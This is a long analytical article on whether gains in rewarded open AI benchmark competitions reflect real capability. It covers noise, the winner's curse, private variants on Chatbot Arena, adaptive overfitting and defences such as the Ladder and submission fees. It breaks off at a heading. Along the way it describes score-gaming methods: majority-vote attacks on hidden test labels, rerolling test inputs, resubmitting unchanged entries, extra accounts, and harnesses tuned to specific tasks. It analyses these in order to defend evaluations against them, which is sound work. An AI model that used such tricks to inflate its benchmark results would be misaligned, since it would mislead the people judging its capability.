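# Do benchmark gains from rewarded open AI competitions reflect real capability?

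## What a rewarded open competition measures, and what its gains are taken to show

In a rewarded open AI competition, anyone may submit a model or an agent, a program scores it on a benchmark (a fixed collection of tasks), and the organiser pays whoever beats the current best score. TAO Daily's *Affine-I Just ‘Benched’ Qwen3-32B across Several Benchmarks* reports that one week of such a competition produced Affine-I, a model that outscored the older open model Qwen3-32B on six of eight benchmarks. The article presents this as evidence of "real software engineering capability".

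Competition records can show that a score rose, but inferring that the system became more capable is justified only if several other things are true, and the score alone cannot establish them.

### Benchmarks, graders and harnesses

A task is a single problem with a defined input and a test of success. The grader decides whether an attempt passed, and the usual score is the pass rate, the share of tasks solved. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, each task is a bug report from a real Python project. The grader runs the project's own tests and passes a fix only if the tests that failed before now succeed and the others still do.

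A grader can be a set of tests, a person, or a language model that compares an answer with a written list of criteria. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, describes the trade-off between programs and models. A program is cheap to run and gives repeatable results, but it may reject a valid answer that nobody foresaw. A model can grade open-ended work, but its verdicts vary and need checking against human judgement.

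A harness is the code that prompts a model, gives it tools and manages its attempts. Anthropic points out that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together. A contest entry can therefore climb the leaderboard, the public ranking by score, without any change to its model.

### How the contests run

Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, describe the loop these competitions commonly follow. A sponsor posts a problem, a scoring program and a budget, and people or AI agents submit entries. If an entry beats the best score so far, the organiser accepts and publishes it at once, and it becomes the baseline that everyone else builds on. In the pure form of the contest, entrants can use as many identities as they like and there is no human referee. Zanolini and Le looked at five public contests and could not establish that any of them met all of these conditions.

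Much of the speed comes from publication, which lets entrants build on earlier work. Later entries therefore also inherit whatever earned the last winner its score, including any quirk that happens to suit the test.

Rewarded open competitions differ mainly in what the organiser pays for and who runs the test. Kaggle, a website that has hosted machine-learning contests since 2010, popularised a form in which entrants see their scores on part of the test data during the contest, and a hidden part decides the final ranking. A $100,000 contest in Zanolini and Le's survey, for making language models run faster on graphics chips, is close to this form because the organiser reruns the top 25 entries on held-out data before awarding prizes. The US standards agency NIST applies the same idea outside contests in a programme, announced in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers cannot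 access, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Other sponsors name a target and pay whoever reaches it. Netflix did this in 2006, offering $1 million to the first team to cut the error of its film-rating predictions by 10%.

In speed-record competitions, entrants try to reach a fixed level of performance in the least time. In the NanoGPT speedrun, they train a small language model to a set accuracy on eight graphics chips, and 92 records between May 2024 and August 2026 cut the time from 45 minutes to about 40 seconds. Entrants run the training themselves and post the logs. Zanolini and Le found no documented payment, so the reward seems to be the record itself.

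Some networks pay in their own cryptocurrency, and Bittensor is the main example. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) counts 128 active subnets, each a separate market for one kind of AI work with up to 256 participants. Maymin, a finance scholar, co-owns a project on the network. Miners do the work, which in a model contest means submitting models, and validators score it. The protocol creates new tokens and gives 41% to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's owner. In March 2026, these tokens were worth about $1.2 million a day across the network.

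Roughly every 72 minutes, the protocol combines the validators' scores, giving more weight to validators with more tokens staked (locked up as a deposit) and pulling outlying scores towards the weighted median. It then pays miners in proportion to the result. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) reports that, within subnets, miners' rewards correlated at about 0.5 to 0.8 with their stake but at only 0.1 to 0.3 with the trust scores that validators gave them. The data stop in February 2025, just before Bittensor changed how it values subnets, and a trust score is a limited measure of quality. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat a payout on the network as proof of good work.

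Each subnet's owner writes the rules of its contest. In one run by the company Macrocosmos, miners publish models, and validators constantly download and score them, "like a continuous benchmark" (Macrocosmos, *Subnet 37 Incentive Mechanism*). In another Macrocosmos contest, a new entry must score at least 1% above the leader to replace it (Macrocosmos, *Subnet 1 Current Competitions*).

Affine, the subnet behind Affine-I, gives the entire reward to one winner. According to its developers' introduction, the winning model must beat all others in every one of several task environments. The developers call this design "overfitting-proof" because nobody can win by fitting a single environment, but a model fitted to all of the environments at once could still win.

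The requirements for replacing the champion have also changed. In April 2026, *Champion challenge scoring (winner-takes-all)* (angosr, 2026) proposed that a challenger must beat the champion in ten consecutive rounds. By August, according to an entrant's notes in the *Affine SN120 mining harness*, a challenger needed a lead of more than three standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance swing in a measured result), and validators had accepted 4 of 271 submissions. Supporters conclude from such rules that "each cycle separates real progress from luck" (TAO Daily, *AFFINE (Subnet 120)*), but whether that is right depends on the kind of luck involved.

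### The three parts of a score

Give an entry the same test twice and it will usually get two different scores, because language models choose their words partly at random. Give it another test of the same kind and the score will move again, for a different reason: some tasks happen to suit it. What one would like to know is the true score, the pass rate that the entry would average over endless runs on endless fresh tasks of the same kind. Nobody can observe that. What the leaderboard shows is

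measured score = true score + task-set luck + run noise.

Task-set luck is the part that comes from how well these particular tasks suit the entry, and it is negative when they suit it poorly. Run noise is the part that changes when the entry runs again on the same tasks.

This split is standard in statistics. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied it to language-model testing by treating a benchmark's questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population, and the score on each question as an average for that question plus a random part. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the variation from drawing questions data noise and the variation from the random part prediction noise. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the agency's February 2026 guidance, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on the questions actually in the benchmark, from generalized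 accuracy, which covers all questions like them. Two models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Suppose, for example, that a benchmark draws from two equally common kinds of task. An entry solves the easier kind 90% of the time and the harder kind 10% of the time, so its true score is 50%. If the benchmark's 100 tasks happen to include 55 easier ones and 45 harder ones, the entry would average 0.9 × 55 + 0.1 × 45 = 54 over many runs. If it scores 57 in the contest, that is its true score of 50 plus four points of task-set luck and three of run noise.

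| What the organiser looks at | Score | Luck still in it |
|---|---|---|
| The contest run | 57 | 4 points from the tasks, 3 from the run |
| The average of many reruns on the same 100 tasks | 54 | 4 points from the tasks |
| The average over many fresh sets of 100 tasks | 50 | none |

This result is not unusual. With tasks like these, task-set luck has a standard deviation of four points and run noise has one of three, which combine to five. If the reigning champion also has a true score of 50%, and scored 50 on tasks that neither favoured nor hurt it, the leaderboard records a seven-point gain where there was no progress. A careful organiser who reruns the challenger ten times will get an average of about 54, with a standard error, estimated from the spread of the reruns, of just under one point. The remaining four-point gain will look real, but it comes from luck in the choice of tasks,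 which no number of reruns on those 100 tasks will reveal.

One fresh set of tasks is a fair test but not a perfect one. It takes away the luck of the old set and brings its own, which is as likely to be bad as good. Hence the value of having many tasks. With n tasks and K runs on each, the variance of the average score is

Var(x)/n + E[σ²]/(nK),

where x is the entry's chance of passing a given task and σ² is the variance of a single attempt at it. In the example Var(x) is 0.16 and E[σ²] is 0.09. Raising K shrinks only the run-noise term; raising n shrinks both. Miller works through a case where the chances of passing spread evenly from 0 to 1, and finds that reruns can remove at most two thirds of the variance. In the example above the limit is 36%.

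Wang gives a starker case, in which one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52, and each gives the same answers on every run. Although there is no run noise, the lead of two means little, because a different set of 100 questions would typically shift the number of right answers by five.

When two models take the same test, some of the luck in which tasks were chosen affects both, because a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Subtracting one score from the other cancels this shared part. Wang compared a very large number of model pairs and found that run noise is typically larger than the task-set noise that remains, so reruns help. But a contest gives entrants a reason to look for whatever suits these particular tasks. Once they find it, the task-set part of the score difference is no longer luck and may not cancel.

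The phrase "of the same kind" is the weak point of this scheme. Miller calls the larger population of questions hypothetical, and benchmark makers rarely draw their tasks at random from any larger set. A true score therefore always depends on a judgment about which other questions would have been fair to ask.

Some contests hardly need that idea, because the entry is itself the thing people want. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports on an open contest to shrink a quantum circuit that attacks a common form of cryptography. More than 100 participants and their AI agents produced over 400 accepted improvements. Together these cut the circuit's number of qubits multiplied by its average count of a certain resource-intensive gate by 86.1%. If the smaller circuit works, it is an improvement in itself, and nobody has to infer an ability from it. Luck still played a small part.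 The scoring program derived its 9,024 test inputs from the submitted file, so entrants could try for task-set luck by changing a number in the file that altered the inputs but not the circuit. Zanolini and Le note that 19 of 400 accepted changes were rerolls of this kind.

### From a higher score to a more capable system

Inferring a claim like the one for Affine-I from a contest's result requires the six premises below. Each can fail partly or completely. If one fails, the score is no longer a good guide to the size of the gain or to what improved, though there may still have been a gain.

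1. The gain is not the luck of the selected winner. A leaderboard displays the highest of many noisy scores, and the entry with the highest score is likelier than most to have been lucky. Zanolini and Le tried a check with one run a side on a small language model, and it accepted a change that merely renamed a variable 8 times in 20. If this premise fails, some or all of the gain disappears when someone tests the winner again: the run noise on a rerun, the task-set luck on fresh tasks.

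2. The gain is not tuning to these tasks. Entrants see how earlier entries scored and design the next one accordingly, which is the situation Goodhart's law warns about, a measure losing its value once it becomes a target. If the premise fails, reruns will confirm the gain every time, and it will shrink on tasks that played no part in shaping the entry.

3. The answers were not available. They can reach an entry through the model's training data, through code that the entrant wrote, or through a search during the run itself. If they did, the score measures recall or lookup. A rerun reproduces it faithfully; tasks whose answers nobody has published do not.

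4. A pass means that the task was done. If it does not, entrants may have found out what the grader accepts and not how to do the work, and fresh tasks will not reveal this so long as the same grader marks them, because its mistakes are part of the true score as defined above. Graders also err in the other direction. Anthropic describes its model Claude Opus 4.5 finding a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, and failing the task as written. Repairing such a grader would raise the score of a model that had not changed.

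5. The sample is large enough, on one benchmark and across several. If it is too small, the result cannot distinguish a gain from no gain, and sometimes not from a loss. That is a verdict on the evidence and not on the entry, which may well be better. Leads on several benchmarks at once add weight only in so far as each of them is informative and they are not all picking up the same thing.

6. The tasks stand for the capability named. Suppose everything above holds and an entry really has become better at repairing Python bugs in projects that come with a good set of tests. That is worth having. It is not yet "software engineering", which includes deciding what to build and working where no tests exist, and if the two come apart then the gain is real and the description of it too broad. The same goes for the word "model" in a claim when the improvement was in the harness: the combined system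 did get better, but someone who takes the model and leaves the harness behind may find nothing new in it.

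## Picking the winner from many noisy entries

If ten teams enter a contest and every entry has the same true score of 60%, their measured scores will still differ because of task-set luck, run noise or both. The top score will therefore overstate what the winning entry can do. Statisticians call this selection effect the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

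### The best of N equal entries

The size of the effect depends on how many entries there are and how noisy each score is. Let s be the standard deviation of one entry's error, counting both task-set luck and run noise, and assume for the moment that the errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. All N errors fall below z standard deviations with probability Φ(z)^N, where Φ(z) is the chance that a single one does. The expected value of the largest error is then

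κ_N × s, with κ_N = ∫ z · N φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1) dz,

where φ is the normal density. The constant κ_N is about 1.54 for ten entries and 2.51 for a hundred. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use the same constant and warn against the common shortcut √(2 ln N), which is far too high for small fields. For four entries it gives 1.67, and the right value is 1.03.

For one run on n randomly drawn tasks, an entry with a true score of 60% has s = √(0.6 × 0.4 / n), which is 6.9 percentage points with 50 tasks and 2.2 with 500.

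| Entries, all with a true score of 60% | κ_N | Expected top score, 50 tasks | Expected top score, 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 67.1% | 62.3% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 70.7% | 63.4% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 72.2% | 63.9% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 77.4% | 65.5% |

A hundred equally good entries will typically produce an apparent gain of 17 points on a 50-task benchmark. Using ten times as many tasks cuts this to 5.5 points, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. Adding entries has a diminishing effect, with the first ten raising the top score more than the next ninety do.

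### Shared tasks and unequal entries

These figures are rough upper limits because the entries' errors are not independent. All entries take the same tasks, so if the tasks happen to be hard, every score drops together. This shared error moves the whole leaderboard up or down without helping any one entry win. Only the error specific to each entry contributes to the selection effect, which becomes κ_N × s × √(1 − ρ) if the errors of any two entries have correlation ρ.

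*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) measured such correlations on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Scores correlated at about 0.5 between models from different providers, and at a median of 0.71 between sibling models, which one organisation built on the same base model. For ten entries that each have a true score of 60%, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the expected overstatement of the winner's score from 10.7 to 7.5 points on 50 tasks, and from 3.4 to 2.4 points on 500. A correlation of 0.71 lowers it to a little under 6 points on 50 tasks and a little under 2 on 500.

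Variants of the same model can be less correlated than they seem, though. Yang and Chen trained five variants of one small model and tested them on two benchmarks, one with 14,042 questions and one with 1,319. The correlation between the variants' answers was 0.90 when all questions were pooled, but only 0.46 on a leaderboard score that averaged the two benchmarks. The average gives both benchmarks the same weight, so the smaller one supplies 91% of the noise. An organiser who relies on the pooled correlation may therefore underestimate how much near-identical entries can gain from selection.

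Entries also differ in how good they are, which shrinks the effect further. Suppose true scores vary with standard deviation t, and independent noise adds a standard deviation e. In Hu and Tang's model, the winner's expected lead over the average entry is κ_N × √(t² + e²), and a share t²/(t² + e²) of that lead is real. When t equals e, half of the lead is real. Picking the top scorer therefore does find better entries on average, which is the reason to run contests at all, but their scores exaggerate how much better they are.

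In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much luck inflates the leader's score on real leaderboards, without assuming that entries' errors are independent. For SWE-bench Verified, they drew random samples of about 270 of the 500 tasks, with repeats allowed. They ranked all entries on each sample and recorded how far the winner scored above its own result on the full benchmark. Their estimate is the average excess over 5,000 samples, scaled to the full number of tasks.

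Two of the 173 entries tied for the lead at 79.2%, and picking the winner inflated the top score by an estimated 0.9 points. Treating all 173 entries as equally good and independent would have given an estimate of almost five points. The estimated inflation was larger where there were few tasks and several entries had scores close to the top. It was 3.1 points on the airline part of Tau2-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, and 3.9 on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, each with 50 tasks. It was only 0.2 points on the telecom part of Tau2-Bench, where one model was clearly ahead of the other six.

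To check their correction, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in two, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other. Across 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was off by an average of 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 after it. Selection inflates a score on half a benchmark about 1.4 times as much as on the whole. The estimates use each model's recorded answers, so they cover only luck in the choice of tasks, and any luck in the run itself is extra. Keeping the tasks secret does not help, because entries can also get lucky on a hidden test.

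During 2025 the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated 0.9 points of luck, so each of the seven is weak evidence of progress. Luck does not accumulate over a series of records, however, because each new record replaces one that selection had also inflated. Selection therefore inflates the year's total gain only by the last winner's luck minus the first winner's, which is likely to be a point or so on a benchmark of this size. A rise of ten or twenty points needs another explanation, whether real improvement or one of the other failures.

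The number of tasks that at least one of many agents has solved inflates far more. If each agent solves a task with probability x, at least one of N independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − x)^N. For a task with a 10% chance, this is 65% after ten attempts and 99.5% after fifty. The entry in the earlier example had a 90% chance on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the rest. Ten such agents will together solve about 83% of the tasks and fifty will solve nearly all of them, although each agent's true score is still 50%. The combined figure is useful to someone who can run all the agents and reliably recognise a right answer, for example with a proof checker, but it is not the success rate to expect from running one agent once.

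### Challenges to the incumbent

In contests that accept any entry that beats the incumbent (the current best entry), every submission is a chance to win by luck. If the new entry and the incumbent each get one fresh run per submission and the rules require no margin, an entry that changes nothing wins half the time. An entrant who submits it five times will win at least once with probability 31/32.

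Zanolini and Le tested a change that renamed a variable, altering three lines of a training program but none of its computation. The change was accepted 8 times in 20, which is consistent with a coin flip (95% interval: 19% to 64%). At $100 per unit of progress, those eight acceptances would have earned $8,480. When they averaged three runs on each side and required the improvement to exceed a margin, they accepted the change in none of six comparisons.

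The damage such a check does depends on what people submit. Suppose one submission in ten is a real improvement, large enough to pass nine times in ten, and the rest change nothing. Out of 100 submissions, the check accepts 9 of the 10 real improvements and 45 of the 90 useless changes, so five in six accepted entries improve nothing.

Worse, many submissions lower performance. Hu and Tang studied loops in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores higher. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals were real improvements, depending on the model and task. A slightly harmful change passes a noisy check almost as often as one that has no effect. Hu and Tang show that if every proposal is slightly harmful and each comparison uses fresh tasks, true performance drifts downwards even though every accepted rewrite shows a measured gain.

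Contests tend to overstate even real improvements, because an entry is more likely to be accepted when luck favors it in the comparison. In Zanolini and Le's simulated contest, the recorded gains of accepted entries added up to 6,974 units, while the true total was 3,194. The contest re-measured the incumbent at every challenge, so the luck in each accepted entry's comparison was added to the total separately. The proper way to measure the total gain is to run the first and last entries side by side.

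Some contests instead keep the incumbent's winning score on file. Useless changes then become less likely to pass with each attempt. After r useless copies have been entered, the next must score highest of r + 2 runs, which has probability 1/(r + 2). But a stored score raised by luck also blocks small real improvements.

Hu and Tang's experiments also measure the effect of selection alone fairly cleanly. In a loop's first round, no earlier decision has used the test tasks, so feedback-driven tuning has not begun. The loop picks the best of four rewrites and keeps it if it beats the original. With 16 test tasks, the first-round gains on those tasks were on average 9.1 points larger than the gains on 600 separate questions, and the model predicted 9.0. With 64 tasks the excess was 3.2 points, and with 256 it was 0.1. The model's predictions match the results only on average, and were off by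 several points in individual settings.

Affine's rules are much stricter than a single run with no margin. Under the ten consecutive wins required by its April 2026 proposal, a useless change would pass about once in a thousand attempts, provided that every round used fresh tasks and fresh runs. Under a required lead of three standard errors, one would pass about once in 740. If that margin applied to all 271 submissions up to August and the standard errors were right, chance would account for only about 0.4 of the four acceptances, so most of the four probably didn't pass by chance. But if the rounds reuse tasks, an entry that happens to suit those tasks can win every round, and its lead will look just as solid.

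### Why luck gets paid, and what a fee can do

Zanolini and Le prove that if payments are never negative, no payment rule can reward real gains and pay nothing for luck. With normal noise, a useless change can produce any set of run scores that a real improvement can, though less often. A rule that pays for real improvements based on scores must therefore sometimes pay for useless changes, and with no negative payments to offset this, the average payment for a useless change is above zero. The theorem assumes continuous, unbounded noise, but the same reasoning covers a pass rate whenever a useless change has some chance, however small, of reaching every score that earns money. More runs and a wider margin can make the average payment for a useless change tiny, but not zero.

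That leaves taking money from entrants. A deposit that the organiser could claw back would tie up honest people's money, and a cheat could walk away from a throwaway account. Zanolini and Le propose a fee on every submission instead, together with payment based on fresh runs that played no part in the decision to accept. The fee must be at least

b = p₀ × λ × s₂ / √(2π),

where p₀ is the chance that a useless change passes, λ is the price per unit of gain, and s₂ is the standard deviation of the gain measured on the fresh runs. The last factor comes from the rule that a negative measurement earns zero: if the true gain is nil, the average payment after acceptance is λ × s₂ / √(2π).

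In the simulation, with a $20,000 budget, someone who submitted 100 copies of the incumbent made $16,707 when the runs that picked the winner also set the payout. Using fresh runs to set the payout cut this to $6,172, and adding a fee of $61.78 per submission cut it to roughly zero. Honest entrants also paid about $124 in fees for every $1,005 they earned.

The guarantee depends on honest verifiers, independent normal errors, and a limit on noise that the organiser fixes in advance. The noise limit is the weak point, because entrants write their own code and can make its results noisier. In the simulation, useless entries with twice the planned noise made $10,036 despite the fee. The fee also keeps the prize pot balanced only on average, and the pot ended below zero in 35% to 42% of simulated contests.

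When entries are rerun on the same tasks, the payment still partly reflects luck in which tasks were chosen. A submission fee also does not affect what entrants do before they submit. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, entrants decide how many runs to make and which logs to post.

### Redrawing the test in ECDSA.Fail

ECDSA.Fail, the contest to shrink a quantum circuit, derived its 9,024 test inputs from the submitted file, so entrants could search for a lucky set of inputs on their own computers. Long and colleagues explain that entrants could add pairs of operations that cancel out, which changed the inputs in up to 2^48 ways without changing the circuit's behaviour.

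The choice of inputs matters because many of the circuits are approximate. They save operations by getting a small share ε of inputs wrong, and the program rejects a circuit that fails on even one test input. A circuit passes with probability (1 − ε)^9024. That probability is about 41% for an error rate of one in 10,000. For an error rate of one in 1,000, it is roughly one in 8,000, so a long enough search can still find a pass. An error rate of 1% would take more than 2^128 attempts, so this method works only for circuits with small error rates.

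The count of 19 rerolls among 400 accepted changes may understate how often redrawing helped, because Long and colleagues counted a change as an improvement if it both improved the circuit and redrew the inputs. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) points out that repeated redrawing can also lower the reported cost, because the score uses an average cost over the sampled inputs. Its remedy is to freeze the circuit first and then generate the test inputs independently of it.

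The contest's main result holds up under such a check. Long and colleagues re-ran 42 accepted circuits, spread over the contest, on the same 50,000 inputs. The circuits almost always gave the right answer, and adjusting the scores for the failures hardly changed the downward trend, so luck explains very little of the 86.1% reduction. Luck matters more for the small improvements. Long and colleagues also made a rough estimate for a complete attack, which chains 28 of these circuits, and some of the apparent gains shrank or reversed once they allowed for accumulated errors.

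### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Selection before submission is also central to a dispute over Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operator turns the votes into ratings, and a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one of winning a vote. According to Yang and Chen, Meta tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4, and released the best one.

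Critics argued in 2025 that private testing of this kind, with only the chosen variant's rating published, had distorted the ranking. They simulated a provider whose variants had ratings scattered around 1,200, and reported that picking the best could add 100 points or more. They also entered one model twice, as if it were two, and received different ratings. LMArena, which runs the ranking, gives those ratings as 1,069 and 1,054 in its reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

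LMArena replied that the 100-point figure depended on a spread the critics had chosen arbitrarily. By its own analysis, the boost is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and fades to zero as new votes come in. LMArena also said that the uncertainty ranges of the two identical entries overlapped, and that any provider may test as many variants as capacity allows.

The critics are right that publishing the best of several variants inflates a rating, by the same arithmetic as for the best of N equal entries. LMArena's figure for the size of the effect is plausible. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 equal variants should be rated around 14 points too high. Fewer votes mean a bigger boost. The ranges around the two identical entries were roughly ±20 points. If these are 95% ranges, the standard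 error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 equal variants would gain about 20 points. The overlap of the ranges doesn't justify the practice, because a provider who can enter the same model twice and publish the higher rating benefits from that noise.

LMArena is also right that a lucky boost fades, though only gradually. If the site pools all votes, half of an 11-point boost remains after another 3,000 votes and a tenth after another 27,000. On a fixed benchmark, the boost stays because no new votes come in. LMArena said it would mark a rating as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in after release, if the provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel.

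The critics' 100 points and LMArena's 11 measure slightly different things. If the variants really differ, part of the boost from choosing the best one is real, in that the chosen model does win more votes. LMArena regards this as a service that helps providers find their best model. Neither figure measures whether a model that wins more votes is also better at anything else.

Outsiders rarely know how many variants a provider tried, so Yang and Chen ask how many it could have tried with a published lead still counting as evidence. That number is higher when the variants' scores are more closely correlated. In their examples, 27 correlated variants require the same margin as 5 to 19 independent ones. They applied the method to the top model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which led its comparator by 2.61 standard errors. If the variants' scores correlated at only 0.42 to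 0.56, the lead would still count as evidence after 13 to 17 tries, but not after 27. For it to count after 27, the correlation would have to be at least 0.69, or at least 0.85 under a stricter version that allows for selection in the method's other estimates. Of the 394 gaps on that board between neighbouring models from different providers, 391 were too small to support a claim even without any selection.

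### A set of plausible winners

If the top score is partly luck, the top entry may not be the best one. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, simulated redrawing the test questions, using data modelled on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The reported winner was truly the best model between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

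The paper proposes reporting a confidence set, a list of entries that could each be the best. The method, called multiple comparisons with the best, compares entries on the same questions and repeatedly resamples those questions to estimate how much the differences vary by chance. It drops an entry only if another beats it by more than chance can explain, using a threshold that accounts for all the comparisons at once. The list contains the true best at least 95% of the time. On the benchmarks studied, the list contained between 8 and 35 models.

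Xu and colleagues used a different method on SWE-bench Verified and got a similar result. In their resamples, the two tied leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-place entry 26.4%. They put 13 of the 173 entries in a top tier whose order the data cannot determine. Adding questions makes rankings more certain, but only slowly. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) describes a method that certifies which of two models is better as results arrive. After three quarters of MMLU, the 14,042-question benchmark in Yang and Chen's experiment, it had certified 63% of the true differences among the top twenty models.

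If twenty entries are within a fraction of a point of one another, the reported winner is probably not the best of them. That hardly matters to anyone who wants to use the winning entry, but it matters a good deal to the entrants in a contest like Affine's, where one winner takes the entire reward.

It takes less evidence to show that a contest produced progress than to identify the best entry. The organiser can rerun the starting incumbent alongside the final entries on fresh tasks and check whether it is still in the set of plausible winners. If it is not, at least one later entry is probably better at tasks of this kind, even if nobody can tell which entry is best.

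## Tuning entries on the same test set again and again

Most contests show entrants their scores, and entrants keep whatever changes seemed to help and submit again. If part of an improvement came from luck with the particular tasks in the test set, the next entry keeps that luck and adds to it. This is called adaptive overfitting, which the field of adaptive data analysis studies. The selection effect, by contrast, doesn't depend on feedback, so a hundred entrants who never saw a score would still produce a lucky winner.

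False gains can grow much faster when entrants see scores between entries. If they fix k entries before seeing any scores, the largest error on n tasks grows roughly like √(log k / n), so going from 100 entries to 10,000 raises it by about 40%. If they can use earlier scores to choose later entries, the error can grow like √(k/n), and the same increase in entries can multiply it by ten.

### A high score from random answers

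Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that reaches this faster rate without any knowledge of the subject. Suppose a test has n yes-or-no questions, and the contest keeps the answers secret but reports the score of every submission. The attacker takes three steps:

1. Submit k sets of random answers.
2. Throw away every set that scored below 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the remaining sets gave.

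A random set scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). The sets that survive the second step are the half that scored above 50% by luck, and they beat it by an average of about 0.4/√n. With 500 questions that is 1.8 percentage points, so a surviving set has a 51.8% chance of being right on any given question.

One such set is nearly worthless, but the vote adds up many small advantages. With about k/2 sets voting, the right answer leads the wrong one by an average of 0.4k/√n votes, while chance moves the lead by about √(k/2) votes. The first quantity grows with k and the second only with its square root. Dividing one by the other gives the expected score on the test:

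Φ(0.56 × √(k/n)), or about 50% + 22% × √(k/n) while the gain is small,

where Φ is again the normal probability. With 500 questions and 1,000 submissions, the right answer leads by an average of 18 votes and chance moves the lead by about 22. The majority is then right on 79% of the questions. On fresh questions the attacker is still guessing and will get 50%.

| Questions | Random submissions | Best single submission | Majority vote | Either one on fresh questions |
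|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 68% | 79% | 50% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 73% | 99% | 50% |
| 500 | 100 | 56% | 60% | 50% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 57% | 79% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 100 | 52% | 54% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 53% | 61% | 50% |

The third column is the selection effect alone. The fourth adds a single submission that makes use of the earlier scores.

Rounding the scores is a weak defence. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works if each reported score is off by as much as 1/√n, which is 4.5 percentage points on 500 questions. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which is far too fine to stop the attack. Limiting submissions helps because it lowers k, but it also slows down honest entrants.

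Random answers don't work on most agent benchmarks, because a random edit to a program almost never fixes a bug. The attack can still work if the entrant has two imperfect methods to choose between. Suppose two models each solve 60% of a 500-task benchmark, and each solves 75 tasks that the other fails. An entrant writes a harness that recognises the tasks and assigns each one to a model at random. The entrant submits 100 different assignments, then gives each task to the model that was chosen for it most often in the 50 highest-scoring assignments. If the models give the same results on every run, the score rises from 60% to about 65%. Neither model has improved, and the harness will score 60% on fresh tasks.

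### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence is a leaderboard, the Ladder, that reports less about each submission's score. It compares each submission with the entrant's best reported score. If the new score is better by more than a set step, the Ladder reports it, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, and the entrant learns only that the submission did not beat it by enough.

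This works because a score can't rise above 100%. With a step of 5 points, an entrant can get at most about 20 new scores, however many entries they submit. That limits how much the entrant can learn about the particular tasks, and therefore how many different entries the feedback could lead to. A larger step gives away less but makes the leaderboard coarser. With the best compromise, the error is at most of the order of

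(log(kn)/n)^(1/3),

which grows far more slowly with the number of submissions than √(k/n) does. The Ladder promises only that the best score so far is accurate. That concession matters, because under a standard assumption in cryptography no efficient method can give accurate scores for many more than n² adaptively chosen entries.

The guarantee is too weak to help a small benchmark. For 1,000 submissions and 95% confidence, Blum and Hardt's theorem limits the error to about 22 points on a benchmark of 4,000 tasks and about 45 points on one of 500. Guaranteeing that the error stays within 5 points would take roughly 350,000 tasks.

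The Ladder does much better in practice than in the worst case. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own step, requiring a lead of one standard error in a paired (task-by-task) comparison. They ran the majority-vote attack, adapted to hurt the Ladder, on 4,000 random labels. An ordinary leaderboard soon showed badly inflated scores, while the Ladder's error stayed within what the luckiest of k random entries would produce.

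They also replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams from a Kaggle contest on judging photographs. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, so withholding scores would have done little harm to the ranking. The contest had shown little overfitting, so the replay could not show much benefit from withholding scores either.

The simplest way round the Ladder is to open more accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds, so someone with 100 accounts would force the organiser to use about 100 times as many examples. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team. This removes the advantage of extra accounts and would suit contests that don't limit them.

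Small test sets are harder to protect from repeated tuning. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) simulated an attack on the Ladder using 120 samples, split about equally between training, the public leaderboard and final scoring. They shuffled the outcomes so that none of the 1,000 variables could predict them. The attacker submitted one model per variable, found the last variable whose model had changed the leaderboard score, included it in every later model and repeated the process. After ten rounds, or nearly 10,000 submissions, the error on the Ladder's leaderboard was about 0.4, while the expected error on the final test was about 1, no better than always predicting the average.

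Chaibub Neto and colleagues propose blurring each released score by averaging it over random resamples of the test data. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) proves that a randomised Ladder can reduce the guaranteed error from the order of 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4, where n is the number of test tasks. Halving that error then takes about 5.7 times as many tasks instead of 8.

### Why older test sets held up

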